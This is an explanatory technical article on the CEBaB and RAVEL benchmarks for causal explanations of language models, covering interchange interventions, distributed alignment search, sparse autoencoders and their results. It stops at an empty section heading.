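# CEBaB and RAVEL: benchmarks for causal explanations of language models

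## How causal abstraction tests an explanation of a neural network

CEBaB and RAVEL are benchmarks for methods that explain what language models do. CEBaB (2022) uses models that predict a star rating from a restaurant review. It tests whether an explanation method can estimate how much the predicted rating would change if one aspect of the visit, such as the food, were different. RAVEL (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can find the part of a model's internal state that holds one fact about an entity, such as the continent of a city, and change that fact without changing the others. Both benchmarks come from a group around Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and Zhengxuan Wu at Stanford University and their collaborators. The same group developed causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a neural network.

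The difficulty in all of this work is that an explanation of a network can sound right and still be false. Researchers can read every weight and intermediate number in a network, but they want a shorter explanation in terms of concepts, and such explanations are easy to invent. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) warn in *Causal Abstraction* against "just-so" stories that have no connection to a model's internal workings.

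Causal abstraction tests an explanation by changing the supposed representation of a concept inside the network and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Two other common methods leave the network's internals unchanged. In the first, researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to predict a concept from a hidden vector (one of the lists of numbers that a network computes between input and output). A successful probe shows that the vector contains information about the concept, but later layers may ignore it. The second method, LIME, fits a simple model to the network's outputs on inputs close to a given one, so it gives the same explanation for two networks that behave identically but have different internals.

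### Interchange interventions

A causal model is a set of variables with rules that compute each one from the others. To intervene on a variable is to set it by hand instead of computing it from its rule, then run the remaining rules. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark of interpretability methods, illustrates this with a causal model of two-digit addition that has a variable for the carried 1. For 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1, the tens digit of the answer is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the output is 42. Setting the carry to 0 changes the tens digit to 3 and the output to 32.

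A neural network is also a causal model, and a very large one. Its variables are neurons, which in the benchmark papers means single coordinates of any hidden vector, and its weights supply the rules. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, researchers often intervene on the residual stream, the vector that the model carries from layer to layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer reads and updates this stream, and can affect later layers only through it.

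Suppose a language model adds by carrying a one, and some part of the residual stream at the second number holds the carry. Mueller and colleagues test such a hypothesis with an interchange intervention. They run the model on a base input, 17 + 25, while setting the chosen part of its internal state to the value it has on a source input, 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If that part holds the carry and nothing else, the language model should output 32, as the causal model does after the same swap. An output of 42 would mean that the swap left the carry unchanged, and 77 would suggest that it brought over the whole sum. The language model is unlikely to output 32 by accident, since it is the wrong answer to both questions. Taking the value from a real source input also ensures that it is one the network produces, which might not be true of an arbitrary number.

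One success is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the experiment over many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. Causal abstraction in the strict sense demands more, namely agreement for every input and every matching intervention. If τ translates states of the network into values of the causal model's variables, the condition for an input x and an intervention i is

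τ(network on x, after i) = causal model on τ(x), after τ(i).

Networks trained on realistic tasks rarely meet this condition, and the accuracy serves as a graded version of it.

Intermediate accuracies are hard to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), Li, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a logic task whose answer has the form "(A and B) or C". One internal location scored about 78% when tested as the carrier of the final answer. When they sorted the inputs by which swaps succeeded, "A and B" was false for most inputs in the group where swaps worked. For those inputs the answer equals C, so a location that tracks only C gives the same results as one that holds the answer.

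### Neurons, features and featurizers

The addition example leaves open which coordinates to swap. A model is unlikely to have a single carry neuron, because one neuron rarely corresponds to one concept. Many neurons help represent several concepts at once (such neurons are called polysemantic), and a concept is typically spread over many neurons, as neural network researchers already described in the 1980s. Swapping one neuron can therefore transfer parts of several concepts without transferring any of them completely.

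To address this, researchers first map the hidden vector to new coordinates in which they hope to find the concepts separate. This map is called a featurizer, and ideally it is invertible. A feature is the set of new coordinates hypothesized to carry one concept. To intervene on a feature, researchers apply the featurizer to the base and source vectors, replace the feature's coordinates in the base with those from the source, apply the inverse map, and let the network continue from the edited vector. The simplest featurizer leaves the neurons unchanged. Binary masking can then learn from intervention results which neurons to swap.

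A good match between a network and an algorithm is informative only because researchers restrict the featurizer, usually to a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted non-linear maps can match any network to any algorithm.

### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, proposed a linear featurizer that learns from interventions. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for a small number k of directions in the n-dimensional hidden space that together carry one variable of the causal model. Let R be the matrix whose k rows are these directions, each of length one and all perpendicular to one another. The intervention replaces the base vector with

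h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base).

Here R h lists how far a vector h extends along each of the k directions. The bracket is the difference between source and base in those k numbers. Multiplying by Rᵀ converts this difference into an n-dimensional vector, which is added to the base vector. Everything perpendicular to the k directions keeps its base value.

A toy network from the same paper shows the swap in two dimensions. It computes the logical "and" of two inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its two neurons hold the input rotated by 20 degrees,

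h = (0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂, 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂),

and the network answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. The causal model has one intermediate variable for each input. Take (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source input, and swap the variable for x₁. The causal model now combines a 1 from the source with a 1 from the base and predicts "true".

In the network, the base vector is (−0.34, 0.94) and the source vector is (0.60, 1.28). Swapping only the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, and the network outputs "false". Now let R be the single direction (0.94, 0.34). Then R h_base = −0.34 × 0.94 + 0.94 × 0.34 = 0, and R h_source = 0.60 × 0.94 + 1.28 × 0.34 ≈ 1. Swapping along this direction therefore adds 1 × (0.94, 0.34) to the base vector. The result is (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as predicted.

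The edited vector equals the whole source vector here because the two inputs differ only in x₁. With (1, 0) as the source input, the swap along R again gives (0.60, 1.28) and "true", while copying the whole source vector would give "false". The swap along R agrees with the causal model for all sixteen pairs of base and source inputs. Swapping the first neuron agrees for fifteen of them, so swapping the wrong coordinates can still give 94% accuracy.

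In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance, and DAS has to learn them. A training step goes like this:

1. Draw a base input and a source input, and use the causal model to compute the output that the swap should produce. In the carry example this target is 32.
2. Run the network on the source input and store its hidden vector at the chosen layer and token.
3. Run the network on the base input up to the same place, put h_new where h_base was, and let the network finish.
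4. Compute the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network now gives to the target.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the loss falls, keeping its rows perpendicular and of length one.

The network's weights and the causal model stay frozen throughout. Only R changes, so training searches for directions that already have the required effect.

The researcher still chooses the layer, the token and k. A follow-up, *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns k, the size of the subspace. The original method learned a full n × n rotation, which takes a lot of computation for large models. Huang and colleagues learned only the k directions, as in the formula above, and added a multi-task version, MDAS, which also trains the subspace to leave other attributes unchanged.

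Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and determines whether both pairs contain equal objects or neither does, that is, whether (w = x) = (y = z). The causal model computes the two inner equalities and then compares them. In the first layer, DAS reached 100% accuracy in its best setting, compared with 60% for an exhaustive search over groups of neurons. These results are the best of three runs, measured on the same data used to train R, so they are stronger evidence that a matching subspace exists than that it generalises.

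In their second experiment, they fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. DAS again reached 100% for a variable that records whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, each holding the identity of one word. The network had stored the information needed to work out the relation, and the score alone was not enough to distinguish this from storing the relation itself.

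### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a featurizer that researchers train without concept labels and without a causal model. It rewrites a hidden vector as a few active features out of many. An encoder first maps the vector h to a much longer list of features,

f = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁),

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector as ĥ = W₂f + b₂. Training adjusts the weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to minimise

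‖h − ĥ‖₂ + λ‖f‖₁

over a large collection of hidden vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Huang and colleagues, for instance, expanded vectors of 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features. The hope is that when only a few features may be active at once, each will come to stand for one recognisable concept. Nothing in the loss mentions a concept, though, or the effect of a feature on the model's output.

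The reconstruction error also affects interventions. A rotation has an exact inverse, so a swap in rotated coordinates changes only what the researcher meant to change. An SAE's decoder only approximates the original vector, and in practice the error is never zero. If the network continues from the decoded vector, the intervention therefore alters the network's activations slightly even when no feature has changed.

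After training, someone still has to decide which of the thousands of features encode the concept. The methods therefore differ in what they learn from, both in training and in selecting features.

| Method | What the featurizer learns from | How the coordinates for a concept are found |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | Outputs that the causal model predicts after interchange interventions | The learned directions are the feature |
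| MDAS | The same, plus outputs that should stay unchanged | The learned directions are the feature |
| Binary masking on neurons | No learned featurizer | A mask learns from intervention results |
| SAE, as Huang and colleagues use it | Hidden vectors only | A linear classifier learns from concept labels |
| SAE, as Mueller and colleagues use it | Hidden vectors only | A mask learns from intervention results |

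Huang and colleagues list the SAE's supervision as "none", which is true of the featurizer, but their classifier uses labels to pick the features. The larger difference is that DAS is trained to find directions that pass the kind of test the benchmark later applies to new inputs, whereas an SAE learns its features before anyone chooses a concept.

### How the theory developed, and where CEBaB fits

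Researchers have used causal abstraction, which compares a system at two levels of causal detail, to analyse weather patterns and human brains as well as neural networks. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Atticus Geiger, Hanson Lu, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts applied it to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They intervened at each candidate location for each variable of the causal model, then looked for the largest set of examples on which the causal model held exactly. Work of this kind relied on exhaustive search and gave each variable its own group of neurons, but DAS removed both requirements in 2023.

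An ordinary intervention replaces a neuron's rule outright, so it cannot isolate a quantity that shares its neurons with other quantities. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues removed this limitation by generalising interventions to operations that turn a variable's old rule into a new one. This allowed them to describe DAS, SAEs, binary masking and several other methods in the same terms. They submitted the paper to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in January 2023 and published it there in May 2025.

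Causal abstraction can describe concept effects, the subject of CEBaB. A concept effect is the change in a model's output when one concept in the situation described by a text changes and the rest stays fixed. In the preprint of the theory paper, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define a single causal model that contains the concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise), the review, the network's neurons and the predicted rating. They treat it as deterministic for simplicity, although CEBaB's models are probabilistic. To study food, they marginalise every variable except food and the rating, removing the other variables and combining their rules into the one that remains. The resulting two-variable model, food → rating, is an abstraction of the large model.

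Estimating a concept effect is thus a special case of causal abstraction. The system under study is the network together with the process that produces the reviews, and marginalisation removes the hidden vectors along with other variables. A method could therefore estimate the effect of food correctly without identifying any part of the network that represents food.

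## CEBaB: measuring how a concept changes a classifier's output

Measuring how much bad food would change a classifier's predicted star rating requires the review that the same diner would have written if the food had been bad and everything else about the visit had stayed the same. That review doesn't exist, so for *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to write such reviews.

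CEBaB's toy example starts from a four-star review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". To make the food bad, a worker changes "Excellent lobster" to "Terrible lobster" and keeps the praise for the decor, and the rating falls to two stars. The researchers run a classifier on both texts and take the difference between its outputs as the true effect of food. They then compare this with the effect that an explanation method estimates from the original review alone.

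### The reviews and their edits

The dataset starts from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants on the booking site OpenTable. Edits to four aspects (food, service, ambiance and noise) brought the total to 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each aspect of each text as positive, negative or, if the text did not reveal it, unknown. Five also rated the whole text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the editor's goal.

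Two texts form an edit pair if they come from the same original and differ only in the label of one aspect. The measured effects come from these pairs, which are unevenly distributed across aspects and labels. In 898 pairs the food label changes between negative and positive, but in only 208 does the noise label change between negative and unknown.

Some edits changed more than they should have. Abraham and colleagues print a random sample of pairs, including "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!", rated one star, and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", rated five. According to the labels, the two differ only in ambiance, which is negative in the first and unknown in the second. The researchers also checked 176 cases in which an original had two separate edits with the same goal. In most cases, the two edits' ratings differed by at most one star. A one-star difference is tolerable in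 averages but large for a single pair.

For training, Abraham and colleagues used an "exclusive" split of 1,755 texts, with only one text from each family of an original review and its edits. A classifier that saw two versions of a review could learn the effect of an aspect by comparing them. Real training data rarely includes such pairs, and including them would have made the comparison of explanation methods less fair.

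### From an effect to an error

Let N(x) be the list of five probabilities, one per star rating, that the classifier gives for review x, and let x′ be the edited review. The individual concept effect (ICaCE, for "individual causal concept effect") is

N(x′) − N(x).

One restaurant visit could lead to many different reviews, and in theory the individual effect is an average over all of them. In practice, CEBaB uses a single edited review. Averaging the individual effects over all pairs of original and edited reviews with the same change, such as food from negative to positive, gives the average concept effect (CaCE).

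An explanation method E receives the original review and, if it can use it, the new label c′. The ICaCE-Error is the average, over all edit pairs, of

Dist(N(x′) − N(x), E(x, c′)),

where Dist is one of three distances. The following numbers are invented to show how they differ. Suppose the classifier gives (0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.30) for the original lobster review and (0.25, 0.45, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) once the lobster is terrible. The true effect is then e = (0.20, 0.40, 0, −0.40, −0.20). Suppose also that a method estimates m = (0, 0.40, 0, −0.40, 0). The lengths of the two vectors are 0.632 and 0.566.

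| Distance | Formula | Sensitive to | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | ‖e − m‖ | Direction and size | 0.28 |
| Cosine | 1 − e·m / (‖e‖ ‖m‖) | Direction only | 0.11 |
| Difference of norms | \|‖e‖ − ‖m‖\| | Size only | 0.07 |

If the method had estimated exactly half of e, its cosine error would be 0 and its other two errors would each be 0.32. Lower values are better for all three.

### Effects on diners and effects on BERT

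The crowdworkers' star ratings also make it possible to measure each aspect's effect on human judgement. The table compares how much the crowdworkers' ratings and BERT's most probable rating change when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Change in human rating | Change in BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

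Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets well aligned, and the order of the aspects is the same. But service changes BERT's ratings by almost half a star more than it changes people's, and an explanation of BERT has to match the effect on BERT. The classifier may have learned to treat a rude waiter as a sign of a bad visit in general. A method that relies on common sense about dining could easily miss this and report 0.98, which is correct for people's ratings but wrong for BERT's.

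### The methods and what each may see

Abraham and colleagues adapted six published methods to this task. Two need only the classifier's outputs. CONEXP subtracts the classifier's average output on reviews with bad food from its average on reviews with good food. It therefore gives the same estimate for every review, and that estimate includes the effect of anything that tends to accompany good food. S-Learner fits a logistic regression that predicts the classifier's output from the four aspect labels, then changes the food label and takes the difference between the two predictions.

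The other four methods need access to the model itself. TCAV finds a direction in the hidden space that separates reviews that mention the food from those that do not, and measures how strongly the output responds to a small step along it. ConceptSHAP uses the same directions and divides the output among the aspects using Shapley values, which come from game theory and average what each aspect adds to every combination of the others. INLP repeatedly trains linear classifiers to detect an aspect in the hidden vector and deletes the directions they use. CausaLM trains a new version of the model whose hidden vectors no longer reveal the aspect.

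The baseline, Approx, is much simpler. For the lobster review with bad food, it randomly picks a real review with negative food, positive ambiance, negative service and no mention of noise. It then subtracts the classifier's output on the original review from its output on the one picked. Approx and S-Learner use a separate classifier to label aspects at test time, since human labels would rarely be available.

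These are the errors for BERT with five star ratings:

| Method | Knows the requested change? | Knows the other aspects? | L2 | Cosine | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | Yes | Yes | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | Yes | Yes | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| CONEXP | Yes | No | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| INLP | No | No | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | No | No | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | No | No | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
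| ConceptSHAP | No | No | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | No | No | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the baseline was best overall, with INLP tied on cosine. But with five ratings, S-Learner had the lowest L2 error for all four classifiers they tested (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, which is an older type of network). With two classes, the baseline's L2 error for BERT was 0.19 and the next best was 0.31, but CONEXP and S-Learner had lower cosine errors. INLP tied with the baseline on cosine for BERT and RoBERTa, but its cosine error on GPT-2 was 1.00, no better than guessing.

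### Why the baseline did so well

The two middle columns of the table give part of the answer. The last four methods take no input specifying which change the benchmark is testing, so for a review that does not mention the food, they give the same estimate whether the food is to become good or bad. TCAV has a further disadvantage because its direction separates "mentioned" from "not mentioned" and carries little information about quality. Its cosine error of 1.00 is therefore weak evidence against concept directions in general.

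INLP and CausaLM can also only remove a concept, which suits a change to "unknown" but not one from bad to good. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) tests modified removal methods that take the part of the hidden vector that carries the aspect and replace it with values from texts that have the desired label, instead of deleting it. For BERT, this lowered INLP's cosine error from 0.60 to 0.54, and that of LEACE, a newer removal method, from 0.77 to 0.58. The L2 errors fell only to 0.77 and 0.75, and on GPT-2 the cosine errors stayed near 1.00. So being limited to removal explains some of the methods' poor results on BERT, but not their failure on GPT-2.

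The baseline outperforms the other methods even though it is noisy. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) averaged the three distances over five explained models. Approx had an error of 0.58 with one sampled review and 0.49 when it averaged up to ten. Sampling one review with the right label for the changed aspect, without matching the other three aspects, gave an error of 0.66. Matching them therefore reduced the one-sample error by 0.08, which is less than one might expect.

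It also requires knowing what those aspects are. Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, withheld some of the labels from S-Learner, and its L2 error for BERT was 1.10 with one aspect withheld and 1.29 with two. Their own method, which uses the hidden vector to stand in for the missing aspects, had errors of 0.99 and 1.02. In most applications nobody has a complete list of the relevant concepts, so CEBaB's four labelled aspects favour methods that rely on labels.

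The negative result is limited to one task with short texts, on which several well-known methods, in the versions Abraham and colleagues used, did not estimate concept effects better than a lookup of similar reviews. The comparison did not include SAEs or DAS, which appeared a year later, so the result is not evidence about either. CEBaB's reference effects come from changes to texts, whereas an interchange intervention changes a hidden vector. A method that edits hidden vectors can still be tested on CEBaB, as INLP was, but its score depends on whether the edit has the same effect as rewriting the review.

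### Causal Proxy Models

None of the original methods learned from the edited reviews. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with CEBaB, uses them to train a second network, the proxy. The proxy starts as a copy of the classifier and is trained to match its output on ordinary reviews. It also learns to predict the classifier's output for an edited review from the original review plus a special token meaning, say, "food becomes negative". At test time it needs only the original and the token.

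A second version uses an interchange intervention during training instead of a token. The researchers replace a designated slice of the proxy's hidden vector with the same slice computed from another review that describes bad food. The proxy can detect the change in food only through this slice, so training pushes it to store information about food there.

With human edits as training data, the token version reached errors of 0.45 (L2), 0.35 (cosine) and 0.24 (norms) for BERT, while the best earlier results by any method were 0.74, 0.59 and 0.44. This comparison favors the proxies, which were trained on 19,684 pairs of a kind that the earlier methods did not use. When Wu and colleagues replaced the human edits with real reviews matched on their labels, as in the baseline, the errors were 0.63, 0.46 and 0.39, still lower than the best earlier results. More data alone does not explain the gain,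 because adding the human edits to S-Learner's training lowered its L2 error only from 0.74 to 0.73.

The proxy predicts BERT's output without locating anything inside BERT. Even in the second version, the slice that represents food is in the proxy, where training put it. Gat and colleagues add the practical objection that every new classifier needs its own proxy.

### Reviews rewritten by a language model

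Gat and colleagues instead have a language model write the edited review. They prompt ChatGPT to change one aspect and hold the others fixed, run the classifier on the original and edited reviews, and subtract the outputs. The same edited review works for any classifier. The error, averaged over the three distances and five explained models (including two versions of Llama 2), was 0.32 without examples in the prompt and 0.30 with three. T5, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned on CEBaB's human edits, had the lowest error, 0.28. They also trained a model to find better matches among real reviews. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster than generating text, but its error was 0.52.

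A weaker requirement, order-faithfulness, is that if a method ranks one change above another, the first should have the larger effect. This makes it possible to compare methods whose scores are not on a probability scale.

Rewriting the text with a language model looked like the solution on CEBaB, but it is almost exactly what the crowdworkers did to create the reference answers.

### LIBERTy

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, argue that CEBaB partly measures how well a method imitates human editing. They also object that the reviews are short, that four concepts with simple relations are too few, and that human edits only approximate the true effects. The "Shorebreak" pair above supports the last point.

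Their benchmark, released in January 2026, replaces the human editors with an explicit causal model. It has three datasets: interviews with nurses about workplace violence, forum posts about symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. Each has at least eight concepts, and the texts average more than 300 words. Equations with random noise determine the value of each concept, and GPT-4o writes a text from these values, a randomly chosen persona and a template.

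To create a counterfactual, the researchers change one concept and recompute every concept that depends on it, keeping the noise, persona and template fixed. GPT-4o then writes the text again with sampling randomness turned off. In the nurse data, age and years of experience each have three levels, numbered 0 to 2, and experience is 0.8 × age plus noise, rounded. With noise of 0.05, moving a nurse from the youngest group to the oldest changes experience from level 0 (4–9 years) to level 2 (20–25 years). The measured effect of age therefore includes its effect through experience, whereas CEBaB's editors had to keep the other aspects fixed.

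Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models. The table gives averages for some of the methods. Order-faithfulness here is the share of pairs of changes that a method puts in the right order, so guessing should give about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a fine-tuned model | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
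| LEACE (symptom data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

This reverses the ranking from CEBaB. The winning method uses a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on the same prediction task to find real texts that have the desired concept value and hidden vectors similar to the original's. Its lead depends heavily on the model being explained. The error was 0.16 for a fine-tuned DeBERTa but 0.48 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.53 for Approx and 0.58 for rewriting on GPT-4o.

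The poor result for rewriting has at least two possible causes. Toker and colleagues stress that the language model edits according to its own assumptions about the world and has no access to the benchmark's equations. It would have to guess how much experience an older nurse should have. A difference in style may also have contributed, because Gemini 1.5 Pro did the rewriting, while GPT-4o wrote both the reference texts and the texts available for matching. The prompt probably mattered less. In a smaller test on the job applications, telling Gemini to keep all other concepts fixed gave an error of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the prompt used in the main comparison.

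LIBERTy's references are exact only relative to its own equations and GPT-4o's writing. Human checkers found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts overall, but only 85% in the job applications. Like CEBaB, LIBERTy does not yet include DAS or SAEs. LEACE, the only method in the table that edits hidden vectors, had the highest error, but the researchers could apply it only to the symptom data, where removing a concept clearly means that the patient does not have the symptom.

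## RAVEL: separating the facts a model stores about an entity

CEBaB scores a method's estimate of how an output would change, whereas RAVEL scores an actual change to a hidden vector. Suppose a language model completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe", and a method identifies one feature of the hidden vector for Paris as carrying the continent. Huang and colleagues perform an interchange intervention on this feature, with "Tokyo is a large city" as the source input. If the feature carries the continent, the answer changes to "Asia". They then make the same swap in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French", and if it changes to "Japanese", the feature carries more than the continent. Passing both tests is harder than passing the continent test alone, which a method might do by copying Tokyo's whole vector.

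### Entities, prompts and splits

RAVEL stands for "Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models". It covers five types of entity.

| Type | Entities | Prompt templates | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | 150 | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | 100 | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
| Verb | 986 | 60 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular |
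| Physical object | 563 | 60 | Biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | 50 | Duty, industry, work location, gender bias |

Every entity has a value for every attribute of its type. The record for Seattle in the *Dataset Card for RAVEL*, for example, lists North America, United States, English, latitude 48, longitude −122 and the time zone America/Los_Angeles. Some attributes are closely related, such as country and continent, where a city's country determines its continent but not the reverse. Others, such as latitude and longitude, are nearly independent even though both are numbers.

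Most templates query one attribute, either in a sentence or in a structured data format, and some include worked examples. Other prompts, taken from Wikipedia, mention the entity without querying any attribute, as the sentence about Tokyo does. These can only be used as source inputs.

Huang and colleagues divide the data in two ways. The Entity split uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing, with the same templates throughout. This tests whether a continent feature found with Paris and Tokyo also works for a city the method has not seen. The Context split divides the templates instead and keeps the entities the same, which tests whether the feature still works when the question is worded in a new way.

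A swap is informative only if the model has stored the facts involved. Huang and colleagues ran the original experiments on Llama2-7B and kept the entities and templates on which it was most accurate. This left 2,800 entities, with accuracy between 94.3% and 97.1% depending on the entity type.

### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

Three scores summarise the swaps for a target attribute A:

- Cause is the share of swaps, on prompts that ask for A, after which the model gives the source entity's value ("Asia").
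- Iso is the share of swaps, on prompts that ask for another attribute, after which the model still gives the base entity's value ("French"). It is an average over all the other attributes.
- Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso).

The score for an entity type is the average Disentangle score of its attributes, and the overall RAVEL score is the average of the five types' scores.

### How each method picks a feature

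All the methods work on the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name, such as "is" in "Paris". The reported scores come from layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for the other entity types.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the hidden vectors vary most. A linear classifier then picks the coordinates for each attribute, as with the SAE. A penalty pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero, and the coordinates that keep a sizeable weight form the feature.

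This disadvantages the SAE, because an SAE feature can predict the continent well without affecting the model's answer. *SAEBench* (2025), a later benchmark, instead trains a mask to choose which SAE features to swap. The SAE's reconstruction error also affects its RAVEL score.

The adversarial probe uses attribute labels but no interventions. It looks for directions whose removal leaves a linear classifier unable to predict the attribute, and uses them as the feature. Binary masking and DAS are trained only to change the target attribute, so a feature that carries everything about Tokyo would do well in training.

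MDAS adds the missing requirement to the loss. If a type has m attributes, the loss for the feature of attribute A is

L(A) = −log p(source value of A) − 1/(m − 1) × Σ log p(base value of B),

where the sum runs over every other attribute B. Each p is the probability that the model gives to the value after the swap, on a prompt that asks for that attribute. Cities have six attributes. For the continent feature, the loss is therefore −log p("Asia") on the continent prompt, plus one fifth of −log p("French") on the language prompt, one fifth of −log p("France") on the country prompt, and so on. Huang and colleagues extended binary masking in the same way.

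### The results on Llama2-7B

These are the overall Disentangle scores, in percent:

| Method | Entity split | Context split |
|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task masking | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Binary masking | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Replacing the full vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |

Methods that learn from interventions score highest on the Entity split, and MDAS scores highest on both splits. But the averages don't distinguish between very different kinds of error, which can be seen in the city scores on the Entity split.

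| Method | Iso | Cause | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 89.8 | 57.1 | 73.4 |
| DAS | 51.3 | 73.0 | 62.1 |
| SAE | 81.9 | 23.7 | 52.8 |

DAS changes the target attribute most often, but it also changes other attributes too often. Its country feature transfers the country in 84% of swaps but leaves the other attributes intact in only 30%. MDAS scores 16 points lower than DAS on Cause and 38 points higher on Iso.

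The SAE's errors depend on the attribute. Its country feature behaves much like the DAS one, with a Cause of 70.0 and an Iso of 40.4. For the other five attributes, Cause is between 5 and 21 and Iso between 82 and 93, so the main problem on cities is that swapping the selected features rarely changes the answer. Reconstruction error cannot explain much of this, because Iso reaches 93.3 for the longitude feature, about four points below the model's 97.1% accuracy on unedited city prompts.

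### What doing nothing would score

A method that left the hidden vector alone would pass nearly every Iso test, because the model would go on giving the base entity's value. It would fail the Cause tests, except where the two entities happen to share a value. If the model's accuracy is a and the share of such pairs is s, the Disentangle score is roughly

a(1 + s)/2.

For cities, with a = 0.971 and no shared values, this comes to 48.6. The average over the five entity types is 47.7. If one pair in ten shared a value, the figure for cities would rise to 53.4.

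Changing every attribute at once has a similar ceiling. A swap that turned Paris into Tokyo in every respect would have a Cause of 100 and an Iso near 0, for an average of about 50. Replacing the full vector scores only about 40, presumably because the model also draws on other tokens and on what earlier layers have already passed along.

A recent experiment supports the estimated score for changing nothing. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) swapped random subspaces using MIB's version of RAVEL, where half of the test prompts ask about the target attribute. Averaged over layers, the scores on two models were 50 and 51 for country, 55 and 56 for language, and 61 and 62 for continent. We would expect this pattern if random swaps mostly change nothing, since two cities seldom share a country but often share a continent. A score of 62 would require about a quarter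 of the pairs to share a continent.

The SAE's averages of 48.6 and 46.8 are therefore about what a method would score by doing nothing, and they give no evidence that the SAE's features separate attributes. By entity type, the SAE scores four to six points above the do-nothing estimate on cities and physical objects, though shared values could account for that, and seven points below it on occupations. PCA and full replacement score below the estimate overall. On the Entity split, MDAS scores about 12 points above the estimate and DAS about 9 points above.

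The estimate also helps explain the exceptions to the ranking. On verbs in the Entity split, DAS beats MDAS by 51.8 to 49.5, but neither separates the attributes. MDAS has an Iso of 90.2 and a Cause of 8.8, which is close to doing nothing. For DAS, the past-tense feature has a Cause of 92.0 and an Iso of 11.9, while the definition feature has a Cause of 12.0 and an Iso of 90.3, so each feature's two scores average about 50. There may be little for any method to find in verbs, since nearly every verb has its own past tense, and a linear classifier predicted none of them correctly for new verbs. DAS also leads on physical objects, but only by 61.1 to 60.9.

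On Nobel laureates, binary masking (57.8) and the adversarial probe (55.8) beat DAS (55.5) on the Entity split. Masking leads DAS mainly because of the award and birth years, which neither method can change reliably. For birth year, masking has a Cause of 0.3 and an Iso of 98.6, compared with 2.3 and 72.7 for DAS. Masking scores higher because its failed swaps change the other attributes less often. For the laureate's field, which both methods can often change, DAS scores much higher.

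The probe's lead over DAS is wider on the Context split, where it scores 60.1 against 46.5. But the probe's birth-year directions change the answer correctly in only 0.8% of swaps, although a linear classifier predicts the birth years of these familiar laureates perfectly. The classifier has probably learned to recognise each person, which doesn't help find the part of the vector that the model uses to answer.

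### Attributes that resist separation

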